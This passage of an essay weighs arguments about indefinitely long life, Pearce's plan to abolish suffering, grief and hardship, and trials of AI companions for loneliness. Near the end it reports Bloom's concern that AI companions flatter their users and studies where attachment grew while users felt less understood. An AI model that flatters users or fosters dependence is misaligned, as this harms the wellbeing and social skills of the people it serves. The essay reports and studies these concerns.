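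Williams's argument about endless life also does not quite fit its title character, Elina, who could have died in an accident at any time and was bored after about three centuries. According to a summary from IEET, a technology think tank, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler complained that Williams's examples are not really about immortality and, if persuasive, would apply much more widely. If everyone became as bored as Elina after 300 years, that would be a problem for life without ageing, because about 81% of people would live that long at Bostrom's risk of death. But if boredom took 5,000 years, 97% of people would die first. Williams's argument relies on endless time to show that boredom must come, and it does not show how soon.

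### Pleasures that do not run out

The philosopher John Martin Fischer objects that Williams holds endless lives to a higher standard than ordinary ones (Fischer 2016, *Dlaczego nieśmiertelność nie jest taka zła*, the Polish translation of a 1994 article). Williams looks for some activity that could absorb a person at every moment forever. But nobody spends an ordinary life on a single activity, and we think many lives well worth living although they include long stretches of boredom and even pain. An endless life could also mix friendship, work, music and sport. As for losing oneself, the experience of a surgeon absorbed in an operation is still her own, even though she is thinking about the patient and not herself.

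Fischer then distinguishes two kinds of pleasure. Some are *self-exhausting*, so people do not want them again once they have had them. A man who is afraid of heights might climb Mount Whitney to prove to himself that he can, feel proud and deeply satisfied, and never want to climb another mountain. Other pleasures are *repeatable*. Someone who has just had an excellent dinner does not want another immediately, but will be glad of one next week. The philosopher Corliss Lamont, whom Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote, said he had been drinking water for 62 years and still loved it. Fischer suspects that endless life seems dull partly because people think only of self-exhausting pleasures.

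Water is a rather easy case because thirst comes back every day, and no similar process renews our appetite for Rembrandt. The philosopher Shelly Kagan says that after a million years of mathematics, one might meet a problem one had never seen and still think, "so what?" There would always be new problems, but they would no longer feel new. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reply that people who think this way seem to picture life as a library with a fixed number of books, when new books keep appearing, as do new diseases to cure and new people to love. They add that we do not tire of friends as we might tire of facts, because a friend gives us much more than information.

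They are right that the world would not run out of things to do, but Kagan worries that a person could lose interest in them. Nobody has lived long enough for us to know. Forgetting might help, since someone who read *Middlemarch* 600 years ago could probably enjoy it again as if for the first time. But it would help by gradually removing the past that made her who she was, which brings back Williams's worry about becoming someone else.

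Appealing to repeatable pleasures may also fail as a reply to Williams. Wanting a good dinner next week looks like a conditional desire, which gives me a reason to eat well if I am alive but no reason to be alive. In *Life Is Good*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, Fischer denies that only projects can make life worth choosing. He compares a life without them to a long flight with only the airline's magazine to read. The passengers are bored, but they do the crossword, look forward to the next snack, and would not prefer the plane to explode. Fischer accepts that such a life would be meaningless, and that boredom could become bad enough to make death preferable. He claims only that a lack of projects does not always make death preferable. This is plausible, so Williams's first premise is probably false.

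Fischer also borrows a test from Nagel. Suppose that every Monday morning you could choose between another healthy week and a painless death. Nagel and Fischer would both choose the week every time. Fischer says this amounts to choosing to live forever. It doesn't quite, because someone who chooses each Monday can change her mind when she tires of life, while a truly immortal person has to accept all the weeks, including any terrible ones.

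Part of Williams's argument survives. Gorman defends an interpretation of it that avoids the charge of a double standard. He concludes that some people with special psychological features might enjoy an immortal life, but that nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. This is a strong objection to true immortality, because anyone who lost the bet would be bored forever. It is a much weaker objection to a treatment for ageing, because a person who tired of life could stop taking it, as Elina did, though growing old and dying afterwards might be slow and unpleasant.

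### Kass's four benefits of mortality

Leon Kass, a doctor and bioethicist, claims that people enjoy their lives more because they will die, which Williams did not claim. Kass's 2001 First Things essay *L'Chaim and Its Limits*, adapted from a lecture he gave in Jerusalem, contains the sentence about finitude that Bostrom's royal adviser repeats almost word for word. Kass defends the built-in limit on a full human life, but he does not think that any particular death is good, and he sees no benefit at all in the death of a child.

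Kass doubts that anyone who wants a longer life would be satisfied with a modest extension. Ten more healthy years sound reasonable, but so do the ten after that, and he can find no principle for where to stop. Even people who only want to stay healthy until they die might come to hate death more. The French essayist Montaigne noticed that illness made him less attached to life and so prepared him for death. Without that decline, Kass writes, every death would be a shock. He may be right, but few people would choose illness to make death more welcome.

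Kass lists four benefits of mortality: interest, seriousness, beauty and virtue. On interest, he asks whether professional tennis players would enjoy playing 25% more tennis, or whether parents would like ten more years of raising children. Many probably would not, but tennis players already retire in their thirties and find other things to do, and a longer life would give them time for a second or third career. Kass makes an exception for people who want to understand the world, because there is never too much time to learn. He says the best friendships may also be able to keep growing. He considers these exceptions rare, but they seem quite common, since most people have friends.

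Kass wonders whether flowers are beautiful partly because they soon wither, and whether we love things more because we know that neither they nor we will last. But flowers would still wither if people stopped ageing. His question of how deeply one deathless person could love another is harder to answer, because people often value each other more after a bad diagnosis. But couples who did not age could still lose each other. If each partner had a 0.07% risk of dying each year, they would have about 700 years together on average before one of them died. It seems unlikely that they would love each other less because they expected 700 years together instead of 50.

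Kass's fourth benefit is virtue, which he thinks depends on being able to give one's life for something. "The immortals cannot be noble," he writes, and he admires Odysseus for turning down the goddess Calypso's offer of immortality and going home to his wife. In "Mortal Immortals" (1989), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum similarly argued that the Greek gods could not be courageous, because they never risked death. This argument applies only to true immortality. A firefighter who did not age could still die in a fire, and would be giving up 1,400 expected years instead of 40. A rescue with a one in a thousand chance of killing him would shorten his life by about 17 months on average, compared with about two weeks for somebody with 40 years left. People with so much to lose might become too cautious to rescue anybody.

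Kass also thinks that a longer life would not give people what they most deeply want, which he describes as wholeness, wisdom, goodness and closeness to God. In his view, endless "more of the same" would leave us just as incomplete, and chasing it could distract us from living well. He may be right about what people most deeply want. But people have good reasons to want a longer life even though it would not provide this, just as they have good reasons to want a hip replacement.

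### Does a serious life need a deadline?

Kass's second benefit is the one other philosophers have taken most seriously. He suspects that most people would not take life seriously without a limit on their time, and he contrasts Homer's heroes with the gods, who are beautiful, idle and rather shallow. Nussbaum made a similar claim in a 1994 passage that Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote. She says that we could not explain the intensity with which people raise a child or make a work of art without their awareness that such chances are finite. She later changed her mind, and in "The Damage of Death" (2013) she rejected as a false consolation the idea that mortality gives our lives their value.

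Scheffler made a more general version of the argument in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), although he agreed with Williams that living forever would be undesirable. Scheffler held that valuing something partly means giving it priority over other things, and that people have to set priorities because their time is scarce. Someone with unlimited time could eventually do everything. The philosopher Todd May, for example, wrote manuscripts for a couple of novels but could not become both a novelist and a philosopher. If he were immortal, he could have been one and then the other. May thinks immortality would remove one of life's great sadnesses, the regret of never having tried, but would also make our choices matter less.

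Scheffler also argued that we understand a life as a series of stages, such as childhood, adulthood and old age, each with its own tasks and rewards. We admire a child for learning to read and an old man for still running marathons because we know roughly where each is in a life of a certain length. He thought that if lives had no such length, we could hardly apply our ideas of success and failure to them.

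The argument from stages applies partly to life without ageing. People would still be children and still raise small children, but there would be no old age, and no middle of life either, because nobody would know when a life was half over. Without these stages, people would lose some familiar standards, but they have replaced such standards before. For example, nobody now thinks a woman is late if she isn't a grandmother by 30. Even if someone lived for 900 years, we could still admire her for learning the violin in two years.

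Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin say that a lack of urgency would be a problem only for the truly immortal, because anyone else could die at any moment. They cite the writer Stephen Cave, who warns that a faulty brake cable could end even a life of a few million years. They add that we live much longer than people did 150 years ago and have not become listless. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because adults have long known that they might reach 70.

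Their main argument is also too hasty. At a yearly risk of death of 0.07%, a man who puts off writing his novel for ten years has a 99.3% chance of surviving to write it, and he can then put it off for another ten years at the same odds. Kass wrote that people need a deadline that is "not out of sight", and a life without ageing would still end but would have no deadline. So if people do get their sense of urgency from the approach of death, Kass's argument does apply to an indefinite lifespan.

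In "Death is Overrated", an essay that The Philosopher (2026) reprinted in *Your Sunday Read*, the philosopher Rivka Weinberg argues that people credit death with effects that mostly come from time. A couple has to hire a band before the wedding, a man has to speak to the woman on the platform before her train leaves, and parents have to show their children love while the children are still small. These deadlines would still apply if everybody lived forever. Love would still be risky, because the woman on the platform might say no. Time also gives a life its shape by putting events in order. An endless life would have no final chapter, but it could still have a story, as a soap opera does.

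Young adults provide some evidence for Weinberg's view. At 20, people already have the low risk of death that Bostrom assumes, and old age seems very far away to most of them, yet they still fall in love and work hard for exams. This evidence is imperfect, because they know they won't be young for long, and that may be what makes them hurry. But a student who revises all night is more likely to be motivated by an exam in the morning than by her death decades later.

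Weinberg's answer works less well for things that can always wait, such as May's novel, which has no set date as the exam does. Without ageing, many people might go on meaning to write a novel for centuries. But many people who mean to write one never start even now. Those who wanted a deadline could agree one with a publisher, which would probably motivate them more than the distant prospect of death.

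Weinberg does not recommend living forever, because she thinks time also destroys what it makes possible. Someone who never died would see her paintings burn and her friendships fade, and would know that whatever she cared about now would be lost too. Her memories might also fade, until little connected her with the person she used to be. *Holism, Particularity, and the Vividness of Life* (2022) raises a related difficulty for Fischer. If a life's meaning comes from how its parts form a whole, it is hard to see how an endless life could have that kind of meaning and still be recognisably human.

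That difficulty concerns an endless life, but fading memory would affect anyone who lived for a very long time. Most of us remember little from before we were five, and a woman of 900 might remember as little of her first marriage. She would have lost something, but much less than if she had died at 80, and keeping a diary could preserve some of the details.

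## Should all suffering be abolished, or only some of it?

A very long life would not benefit someone who spent it in agony, and most people who hope to live longer also hope to suffer less, though few hope to end suffering entirely. The British philosopher David Pearce does, and he has spent 30 years arguing for *abolitionism*, the view that technology should end all involuntary suffering, in animals as well as people. He would get rid of grief, jealousy and boredom as well as physical pain.

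### Pearce's plan

In *The hedonistic imperative*, Pearce (1995) proposed first boosting the brain's dopamine system, which drives reward, then strengthening the effects of serotonin, which scientists associate with calm, and finally removing the genetic basis of suffering. He made the case more fully in a talk at Oxford, *The Abolitionist Project* (HedWeb, 2007).

In the talk, Pearce argues that better living conditions could never be enough. Each person has a partly inherited *set-point*, a level of happiness they tend to return to after good or bad luck. Even with eternal youth and unlimited wealth, people might be no happier on average than hunter-gatherers were. Pearce mentions studies suggesting that people who lose the use of their limbs are about as happy six months later as they were before. But there is better evidence against this from the psychologist Richard Lucas (2007), who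 used surveys that had followed people since before they became disabled and found large, lasting falls in life satisfaction. If bad conditions can make people lastingly unhappy, good conditions can presumably do more than Pearce allows. He is right, though, that no social reform would end migraine or jealousy.

Pearce sees three ways of ending suffering. The most direct is *wireheading*, stimulating the brain's reward circuits through electrodes. Rats given a lever that does this keep pressing it until they collapse. Pearce decides against wireheading, at least for now, because people in constant, uniform bliss would stop responding to the world and not want to bring up children. Better drugs would help, but he considers them a stopgap, since hardly anyone wants to medicate every child from birth. He prefers to edit genes. His models are *hyperthymic* people, who are always very happy but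 happier at some times than at others, and tend to be energetic and productive.

In notes on his website, HedWeb (2026), Pearce lists about a dozen genes whose modification might make unpleasant experience trivial. He concedes that such genes often have several functions and that their effects depend on a person's environment. In the interview *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce and Joy, 2025), he expected suffering to last at least several more centuries. By 2026 he thought AI might be able to design the right gene variants much sooner, perhaps in time to end suffering this century, but he feared politics would get in the way.

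Pearce is a *negative utilitarian*, who thinks that preventing suffering is all that ultimately matters. He admits that he would press an off-switch for all suffering if one existed, although the usual objection is that this would mean ending all life. Abolitionism does not depend on that theory. His more persuasive argument is that anyone with a hand on a hot stove knows that agony is bad, and that it cannot be any less bad when it happens to somebody else. This argument works best for agony, because a person in agony only wants it to stop. It is weaker for grief, which a widow may not want to lose.

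Pearce suspects that resistance to his plan is mostly status quo bias. He asks us to imagine meeting an alien civilisation whose members have been happy all their lives, and doubts that many people would urge them to bring suffering back. He is probably right, but we can refuse to inflict suffering on people and still think they lack something. If the aliens stayed cheerful when their children died, we would not try to make them miserable, but we might not want to become like them.

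He also thinks the belief that people need emotional pain may one day seem as quaint as some nineteenth-century medicine. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* cites Charles Meigs, an American professor of obstetrics who called labour pains a "desirable, salutary" manifestation of the life force, and an 1847 medical journal that reported a belief that pain was necessary in surgery. Meigs was wrong about childbirth, but it is harder to say whether people would do well without any pain.

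### Can smaller pleasures do the work of pain?

Pain signals that something is wrong, and Pearce wants to keep that information. In *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, Pearce and Raal (2025) discuss a rough scale on which human feelings now run from −10 to +10. Pearce would like them to run from +70 to +100. A burn would then feel much worse than a good dinner, but better than anything anyone feels today. The arithmetic works because the information lies in the differences between readings. A thermometer with 80 added to every number would detect a fever just as well. The new range would also be wider than the old one, at 30 points instead of 20.

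But a warning also has to make people act. Pearce uses the example of lovemaking, which has better and worse moments but is pleasant throughout. Lovers respond to those differences, but their lives seldom depend on it. If a mountaineer got frostbite, her happiness might drop from +95 to +70 and still be higher than anyone's today, so she might not turn back before the summit.

The surgeon Paul Brand found that pain is hard to replace. He treated people with leprosy, which destroys the nerves that carry pain, and tried fitting their gloves and shoes with pressure sensors that sounded a warning. Patients who wanted to finish what they were doing ignored it. When Brand used an electric shock instead, on a part of the body that still had feeling, some patients switched the device off before doing anything that might trigger it. He concluded that a warning has to hurt and has to be out of the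 patient's control. Pearce could reply that a buzzer does not affect anyone's happiness, and that nobody could switch off a signal built into the brain. That reply is fair but untested, since nobody has yet lived with such a signal.

### People who feel little or no pain

Some rare genetic conditions remove pain without replacing it. *A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl* reports that children with *congenital insensitivity to pain* bite their tongues and fingers, burn themselves and break bones without noticing, and that these injuries contribute to their shorter lives. *Conservative Treatment or Surgical Treatment* (Yu, Tu and colleagues, 2020) describes a boy who came to the clinic with five painless leg fractures in two years. The geneticist James Cox and colleagues (2006) heard of a boy in Pakistan who entertained crowds by putting knives through his arms and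 walking on burning coals. He died at about 14, after jumping off a roof, before they could examine him.

*Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes a British girl who began biting her fingers at six months, when she was teething, and showed no distress. At four she broke a bone in her foot, but doctors mistook the injury for a skin infection and didn't X-ray it for weeks. By five, though, she had learned not to bite her fingers, because adults had taught her and reasoned with her. Explanation can therefore provide some of the protection that pain does, and Al-Hroub, Al-Salahat and colleagues (2024) note that careful medical attention can lengthen these patients' lives. But a child has to remember what she was told, and explanation can't alert her when her appendix is about to burst.

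Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, is a more encouraging case for Pearce. She came to doctors' attention at 66, when she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after a hand operation that most people find very painful. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) reports that she had felt little pain all her life. She often noticed a burn only when she smelled her flesh burning, and Scotch bonnet chillies gave her only a "pleasant glow". She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said that she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. She often forgot words mid-sentence.

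Two features of Cameron's DNA affect an enzyme called FAAH, which breaks down anandamide, a substance made by the body that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. One is a common variant of the FAAH gene that makes the enzyme less active. The other is a deletion of about 8,000 DNA letters in a neighbouring gene, which the researchers named FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained 70% more anandamide than that of four other people, and roughly three times as much of two related substances. Her son, who has the deletion but not the variant, is only partly insensitive to pain.

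In *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023) cut a similar stretch of DNA out of human cells in the laboratory, and the activity of the FAAH gene fell by about half. This makes it much more likely that the missing DNA helps to explain Cameron's condition. Turning the discovery into a treatment may be difficult. Companies had spent 20 years developing drugs that block FAAH, but none had come into clinical use by 2023. One caused a fatal brain reaction in a trial, apparently because it acted on more than FAAH.

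Pearce wants scientists to study Cameron both as a model and for unforeseen pitfalls. Her life is good evidence that a person can be almost free of pain and anxiety and still work out what other people need, marry and bring up children. But differences in pleasure did not protect her from burns, so her life doesn't show that they can replace pain. Her hip never hurt, even though the joint was severely damaged by the time she had it replaced. She may also have been lucky. Someone with the same mutations who ignored a burst appendix at 20 would have died before researchers could study them.

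### Would love without grief be defective?

Pope Leo's claim that love cannot do without suffering is most convincing for grief, and a version of it needs no religion. *Do Reasons Expire?* (Marušić, 2018) begins with the sudden death of Marušić's mother at 55. He grieved intensely, and thinks something would have been wrong with him if he had not. He contrasts himself with Meursault, in Albert Camus's novel *The Stranger*, who goes to the cinema with a new girlfriend the day after his mother's funeral. On this view, grief is a response to a reason, much as belief is a response to evidence. The pain of grief does not make the loss less sad, just as the comfort of a belief does not make it true.

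Grief could be the fitting response to a death and still not be worth the pain, just as a joke can be funny even when it would be wrong to laugh. So the argument also needs the claim that it is good to respond fittingly when someone you love dies. Most people would probably accept this. A father would much rather his daughter lived, but if she died, he would not want to feel nothing. Like Hurka's argument about compassion, this gives nobody a reason to welcome the death.

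Marušić's recovery makes it hard to say how much grief love requires. Within weeks of his mother's death he could live much as before, and ten years later he hardly grieved at all, although he still loved her and she was still dead. Martha Nussbaum explained that her grief for her own mother faded partly because she adjusted and no longer expected to see her at Thanksgiving. Marušić replies that adjustment explains why the shock wears off, but he had been grieving over his mother's death, not his surprise at it. He doesn't fully explain why grief fades while the loss remains. But if love can outlast grief, it cannot require people to grieve for as long as the loss matters.

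The writer Louis Menand once asked whether grieving people would take a pill that let them feel today as they would in six months anyway, sparing them the weeping and sleepless nights with no loss of love or memory. When a reader put this question to the website AskPhilosophers, one philosopher answered that the thoughts are what matter in grief, so mourners could treat the feelings as they would a headache. This seems right about sleeplessness but more doubtful about sorrow, because a person can know about a death and not grieve. In Camus's *The Stranger*, Meursault knows that his mother is dead but shows little sorrow.

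Cameron may be a better guide than a character in a novel. Genetic Literacy Project's *This 75-year-old Scottish woman doesn't feel any pain* (2023) reports that she has never felt extremes of grief, dread or rage. In an interview quoted in NextDraft's *Pain and Buffering*, she said that she could tell when people were upset and did not think them silly for crying. Nothing in these accounts suggests that she loves her family less than other people do. But she may still feel sad, so her case suggests only that love does not require extreme grief.

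Pearce's proposal goes much further. If a woman at +95 fell to +72 when her mother died, he would say that she had a *functional analogue* of grief, a state that does the same job without feeling bad. She would still be happier at the funeral than anyone today is at their wedding. She is grieving if grief only requires a steep fall in happiness, but not if the death has to feel bad to her, which seems closer to what people mean by grief. The argument therefore counts heavily against a minimum of +70 but hardly at all against a treatment that made grief milder.

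### Does hardship make people better?

Friedrich Nietzsche, whose headaches and failing eyes forced him to give up his professorship at 34, thought it insane to want to abolish suffering. In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), he credited the discipline of great suffering with every advance humanity had made. His best-known claim, that whatever does not kill him makes him stronger, is false as a general rule, since polio left many survivors weaker. Elsewhere he wrote, more carefully, that he doubted whether great pain makes people better but was sure it makes them more profound. He was also thinking mainly of exceptional people, while a policy for everyone would have to consider the many people whom suffering only harms.

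Pearce answers that a better mood makes people more robust, whereas prolonged low mood leads to helplessness and despair. Both men may be partly right, because the effect of hardship could depend on the amount. In "Whatever Does Not Kill Us", Mark Seery, Alison Holman and Roxane Silver (2010) surveyed 2,398 Americans several times over a few years and asked which of 37 kinds of adversity they had been through, such as bereavement, illness and assault. People who had been through some adversity were less distressed and more satisfied with their lives than people who had been through a great deal or none. They were also the least affected by recent misfortunes.

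The study was observational, so something else could explain the difference. For example, people who have never lost anybody may have had few close relationships. The study also measured well-being, not character. That helps Pearce's case, because if the benefit of hardship is that people feel better later, a treatment that made them feel better directly would provide the same benefit without the hardship.

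Many people say that suffering has changed them for the better. The psychologists Richard Tedeschi and Lawrence Calhoun named this *post-traumatic growth* in 1995, according to *The Relationship Between Cognitive Behavioral Therapy and Post-Traumatic Growth*. Researchers usually measure it by asking people afterwards how much they have grown, but people may misremember what they were like before. Patricia Frazier and colleagues (2009) tested whether such reports are accurate by questioning a large group of students twice, about two months apart, on matters such as their relationships and sense of meaning. In between, 122 of them went through something traumatic. The growth these students reported was mostly unrelated to how much their answers had changed. Distress tended to rise among those who reported more growth and fall among those whose answers had improved.

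Nietzsche's kind of depth might take years to develop, so two months may be too short to detect it. But more recent work also suggests that some reported growth is a way of coping. *Understanding Posttraumatic Growth Following Lifetime Trauma* reviews studies that separate "constructive" growth, in which people cope well and feel little distress, from "illusory" growth. In a four-month study it describes, people with illusory growth stayed as distressed as before or got worse. Psychologists still disagree about how much reported growth is real change, according to *Guilt, shame, and fear in relation to posttraumatic growth through psychological flexibility*. Nobody has measured whether suffering makes people profound. The evidence suggests that some people come through hardship stronger, but it does not support preserving hardship for everyone's benefit.

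### Would you enter the experience machine?

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. They would float in a tank with electrodes in their brains and believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, and inferred that we care about more than how our lives feel. If he is right, a technology that ended suffering by cutting people off from the world would deprive them of something important.

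De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, suspected that people refuse the machine because they prefer whatever life they already have. To test this, he told students that they were already in a machine. 87% preferred to stay when real life meant a maximum-security prison, and 50% preferred to stay when it meant being a millionaire in Monaco. In a later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025), he added that people may also be avoiding risk.

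The reversed story has its own bias towards the status quo, since the machine is now the life people are used to. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) describes Dan Weijers's attempt to avoid this bias. Weijers asked 82 people to advise a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine far more. A small majority (54.5%) said Boris should choose the machine, while only 16% of another group would have plugged into Nozick's original version.

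Rowland noticed that life in Boris's machine was also much more fun, so people might have valued reality but valued the pleasure more. He gave 81 people a version in which both lives would be equally happy, and 73 of them chose reality. Of the other eight, seven had ticked the wrong box by accident or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant. Rowland's result is strong evidence that people care about reality, but not that they care about it very much, because even a slight preference would decide between two equally happy lives. The earlier surveys suggest that many people would give up reality for enough happiness, or to escape enough misery.

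Pearce points out that none of this counts much against editing genes to raise people's happiness set-point, because they would still write real novels and have real friends. He thinks it would be wrong to retreat into an experience machine while the world still has serious problems, but would love to enter one in old age. Nozick's argument does apply to relief that depends on a false belief, such as a drug that made a widow think her husband was away on a trip.

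### The Buddhist aim of ending suffering

Buddhists have been trying to end suffering for some 2,500 years, so the aim long predates AI. According to the Buddha's four noble truths, life involves suffering, craving causes it, it can cease, and a path of ethics, meditation and wisdom leads to its end. One early text compares suffering to two arrows. The first is bodily pain, which even a wise person feels. The second is the distress most people add to that pain, which training can prevent.

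This directly challenges the argument from grief. In the traditional account of the Buddha's death, some of his monks weep and throw themselves on the ground, while those who have overcome craving calmly reflect that nothing lasts. The story treats the calm monks as wiser and does not suggest that they loved him less. Another early text recommends feeling towards all beings as a mother feels towards her only child. A critic could reply that a mother loves one particular child, and that someone who could lose that child calmly would not love the child in the same way. The two sides disagree about whether attachment is part of love or spoils it.

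Pearce thinks Buddhists have no reason in principle to object to biotechnology if it works. He adds that people could keep their desires, and that a society without desire might stagnate. But if craving is the problem, his plan would leave it in place. Somebody who had fallen from +100 to +70 would still want to get back to +100, and early Buddhists counted the passing of pleasure as a kind of suffering. Their texts describe gods who live blissfully for ages, then die and are reborn. These gods are less likely than humans to seek liberation because they are so comfortable. Pearce replies that pleasures may seem unsatisfactory only because of how our brains now work.

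For the same reason, treating Cameron as enlightened is misleading, although Astral Codex Ten's *Profile* playfully calls her a "Bio-Arhat", after the Buddhist term for someone who has reached liberation. A Buddhist would ask whether she has stopped craving things, and an anxiety score of zero does not show that she has.

### From cluster headache to mourning

The case for keeping suffering is far better for some kinds than for others.

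| Kind of suffering | Is it a useful warning? | Is it a fitting response? | Might it build resilience? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster headache | No | No | No good evidence |
| Pain of a burn | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Severe depression | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes, at great cost |
| Fear of a real danger | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, in small amounts |
| Guilt after doing wrong | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
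| Mourning | No | Yes | Uncertain |

Cluster headaches are attacks of extreme pain around one eye, which last from 15 minutes to three hours and can come several times a day. The pain does not warn of an injury and, unlike grief, it is not about anything. Even someone who accepts every argument for keeping grief and hardship has no reason to keep this pain. Much chronic pain is similar, because it continues long after an injury has healed.

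The pain of a burn is useful because it makes people pull their hands away. That is a reason to keep it only until something else protects them as well. Patients lose nothing by missing this warning during surgery, because the doctors already know about the wound. Fear is useful in the same way, but it can also be a fitting response to danger. A parent who felt no fear as their child ran towards a busy road would seem to have misunderstood what was happening.

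Depression can follow a real loss, and then part of it may be a fitting response. But it often has no clear cause, or makes people feel worthless when they are not. Curing it would usually bring them closer to reality, so Nozick's argument supports treatment.

Guilt may be even harder to give up than grief. If a drunk driver killed a child and felt wonderful, most people would think he had not grasped what he had done, even if he promised never to drink again. That does not mean he should suffer for the rest of his life, or that his guilt does the child's parents any good.

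Abolitionists and their critics disagree most about mourning, but even there they could agree on a good deal. A widow's sleeplessness and loss of appetite are not part of loving her husband, and a doctor could treat them without reducing her sorrow. She might also want a few days' relief from the sorrow itself so that she could look after her children, and then want the sorrow back.

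## What happens where AI already relieves loneliness and grief?

Many people already use AI to ease painful feelings. Some talk to *AI companions*, chatbots that act as a friend or partner, and others confide in general chatbots such as ChatGPT. A few talk to chatbots that imitate somebody who has died. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found that 33% of 2,028 British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. These are early cases of technology that treats a feeling without removing its cause, since a chatbot does not give a lonely man a human friend or bring back a widow's husband.

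### Loneliness as a signal

The psychologist Paul Bloom has argued both sides of this question. He, two other psychologists and a philosopher argued in "In Praise of Empathic AI" (2024) that chatbots can express empathy without some human biases. They thought this could improve human welfare, but also saw serious pitfalls. In his New Yorker essay "A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That's a Problem" (2025), Bloom considered what might happen if AI companions worked too well.

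Bloom draws on neuroscientist John Cacioppo's idea that loneliness is a biological signal, like hunger or pain. Early humans who lost touch with their group risked dying or leaving no descendants. Loneliness still pushes people to text a friend or consider what they are doing that drives others away. If it were painless, we might settle into isolation, just as we would starve if hunger felt good. Bloom thinks something similar has already happened to boredom, which used to prompt people to find something worth doing but now leads them to pick up their phones.

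He also worries that AI companions flatter their users. A companion never looks bored, as a friend would after hearing enough about your holiday, so a teenager who talked mostly to a companion might not learn to notice when he is boring people. This separate problem may be easier to solve, because users could ask for a blunter companion, but a blunt companion that ended loneliness would still take away a reason to go out and meet people.

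Loneliness works well as a signal when a student feels lonely in her first week and joins a choir. It may work badly for people who have been lonely for years, for whom it is more like chronic pain than a useful warning. According to research cited in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), they can come to distrust others and lose the motivation to approach them.

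Bloom makes an exception for people who cannot act on the signal, especially the elderly and the cognitively impaired. In the Nautilus interview *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025), he gives the example of an 80-year-old with dementia whose family never visits. A chatbot would talk to her for hours, even if she kept repeating herself. It would be cruel to withhold that comfort to preserve a warning she cannot act on. But her chances of having company depend partly on other people. Her relatives might visit even less once they knew she had something to talk to, and a care home might employ fewer staff. The exception is safest when somebody is still trying to arrange human company in addition to the chatbot.

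### Relief straight after a conversation

Chatbots seem to make people feel less lonely for a while. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, measured loneliness before and after a single session. Talking to an AI companion reduced it about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another experiment, a companion reduced loneliness consistently over a week. The main reason appeared to be that people felt heard.

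A questionnaire given straight after a conversation can't easily distinguish someone who has become less lonely from someone who has just cheered up. Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist who ran a longer trial, told 404 Media (*Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*) that making people happy for a moment "is not that hard".

### What happens over several weeks

Li and colleagues randomly divided 296 first-semester students at the University of British Columbia into three groups for two weeks. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), one group texted another new student every day, a second texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, and a third wrote one sentence a day in a journal. On the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire, loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a person. It fell by about 2%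 in both other groups, 404 Media reported. Sam did improve students' moods more than the journal did.

The trial has some limits. The pairs of students met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting, which may have given them a head start, and most participants were not very lonely to begin with, as Petrova (2026) points out in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*. A third of the pairs exchanged contact details at the end, so some of the benefit may have come from the prospect of a real friendship.

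In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, 183 American adults spent at least ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika, a popular AI companion, or playing word games. After 21 days, among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, again measured on the UCLA scale, or in a broader measure of social health. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

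Guingrich and Graziano also asked people how much they wanted company, support or someone to talk to, on a scale from 1 to 5. If Replika had muted the signal Bloom describes, its users should have wanted these things less. After a week they wanted them more than the people playing word games did, averaging 1.95 against 1.46. The gap was similar after two weeks but had gone by the third. The researchers compared several measures at several times, so the gap may have been due to chance, but it does not support the idea that a companion makes people stop wanting company.

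Kirk and colleagues ran the largest of these trials. In it, 2,028 people talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 had only one conversation. The researchers made some versions of the model friendly and others cold and formal by directly adjusting its internal activity. In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. People with a friendly version were also about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and that sadness grew over the month. Everyone's sense that the AI understood them declined. Four weeks of use brought "no discernible benefit to psychosocial health".

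Kirk and colleagues compare this to how people can keep wanting something after they have stopped enjoying it much. The comparison is reasonable, though missing someone is not in itself a sign of harm, since people miss their friends too. I find it more worrying that attachment grew while people felt less understood, because feeling understood is much of what makes a friendship good.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues had 981 adults use ChatGPT for 28 days. Loneliness fell very slightly (a coefficient of −0.02, on a scale from 1 to 4), but everyone had a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could explain the fall. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier (0.03) and socialised less (−0.05, on a scale from 0 to 5). The researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and the topics, but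 participants largely decided how long to talk, so lonelier people may have talked for longer.

These trials suggest that Bloom's fear has not come true, because the companions did not end loneliness. But someone who spends every evening with a chatbot could lose time she might have spent making friends and still be lonely. The trials also cannot show what people would do if a companion did end their loneliness, and a few weeks is too short to detect a teenager slowly becoming less able to get along with people.

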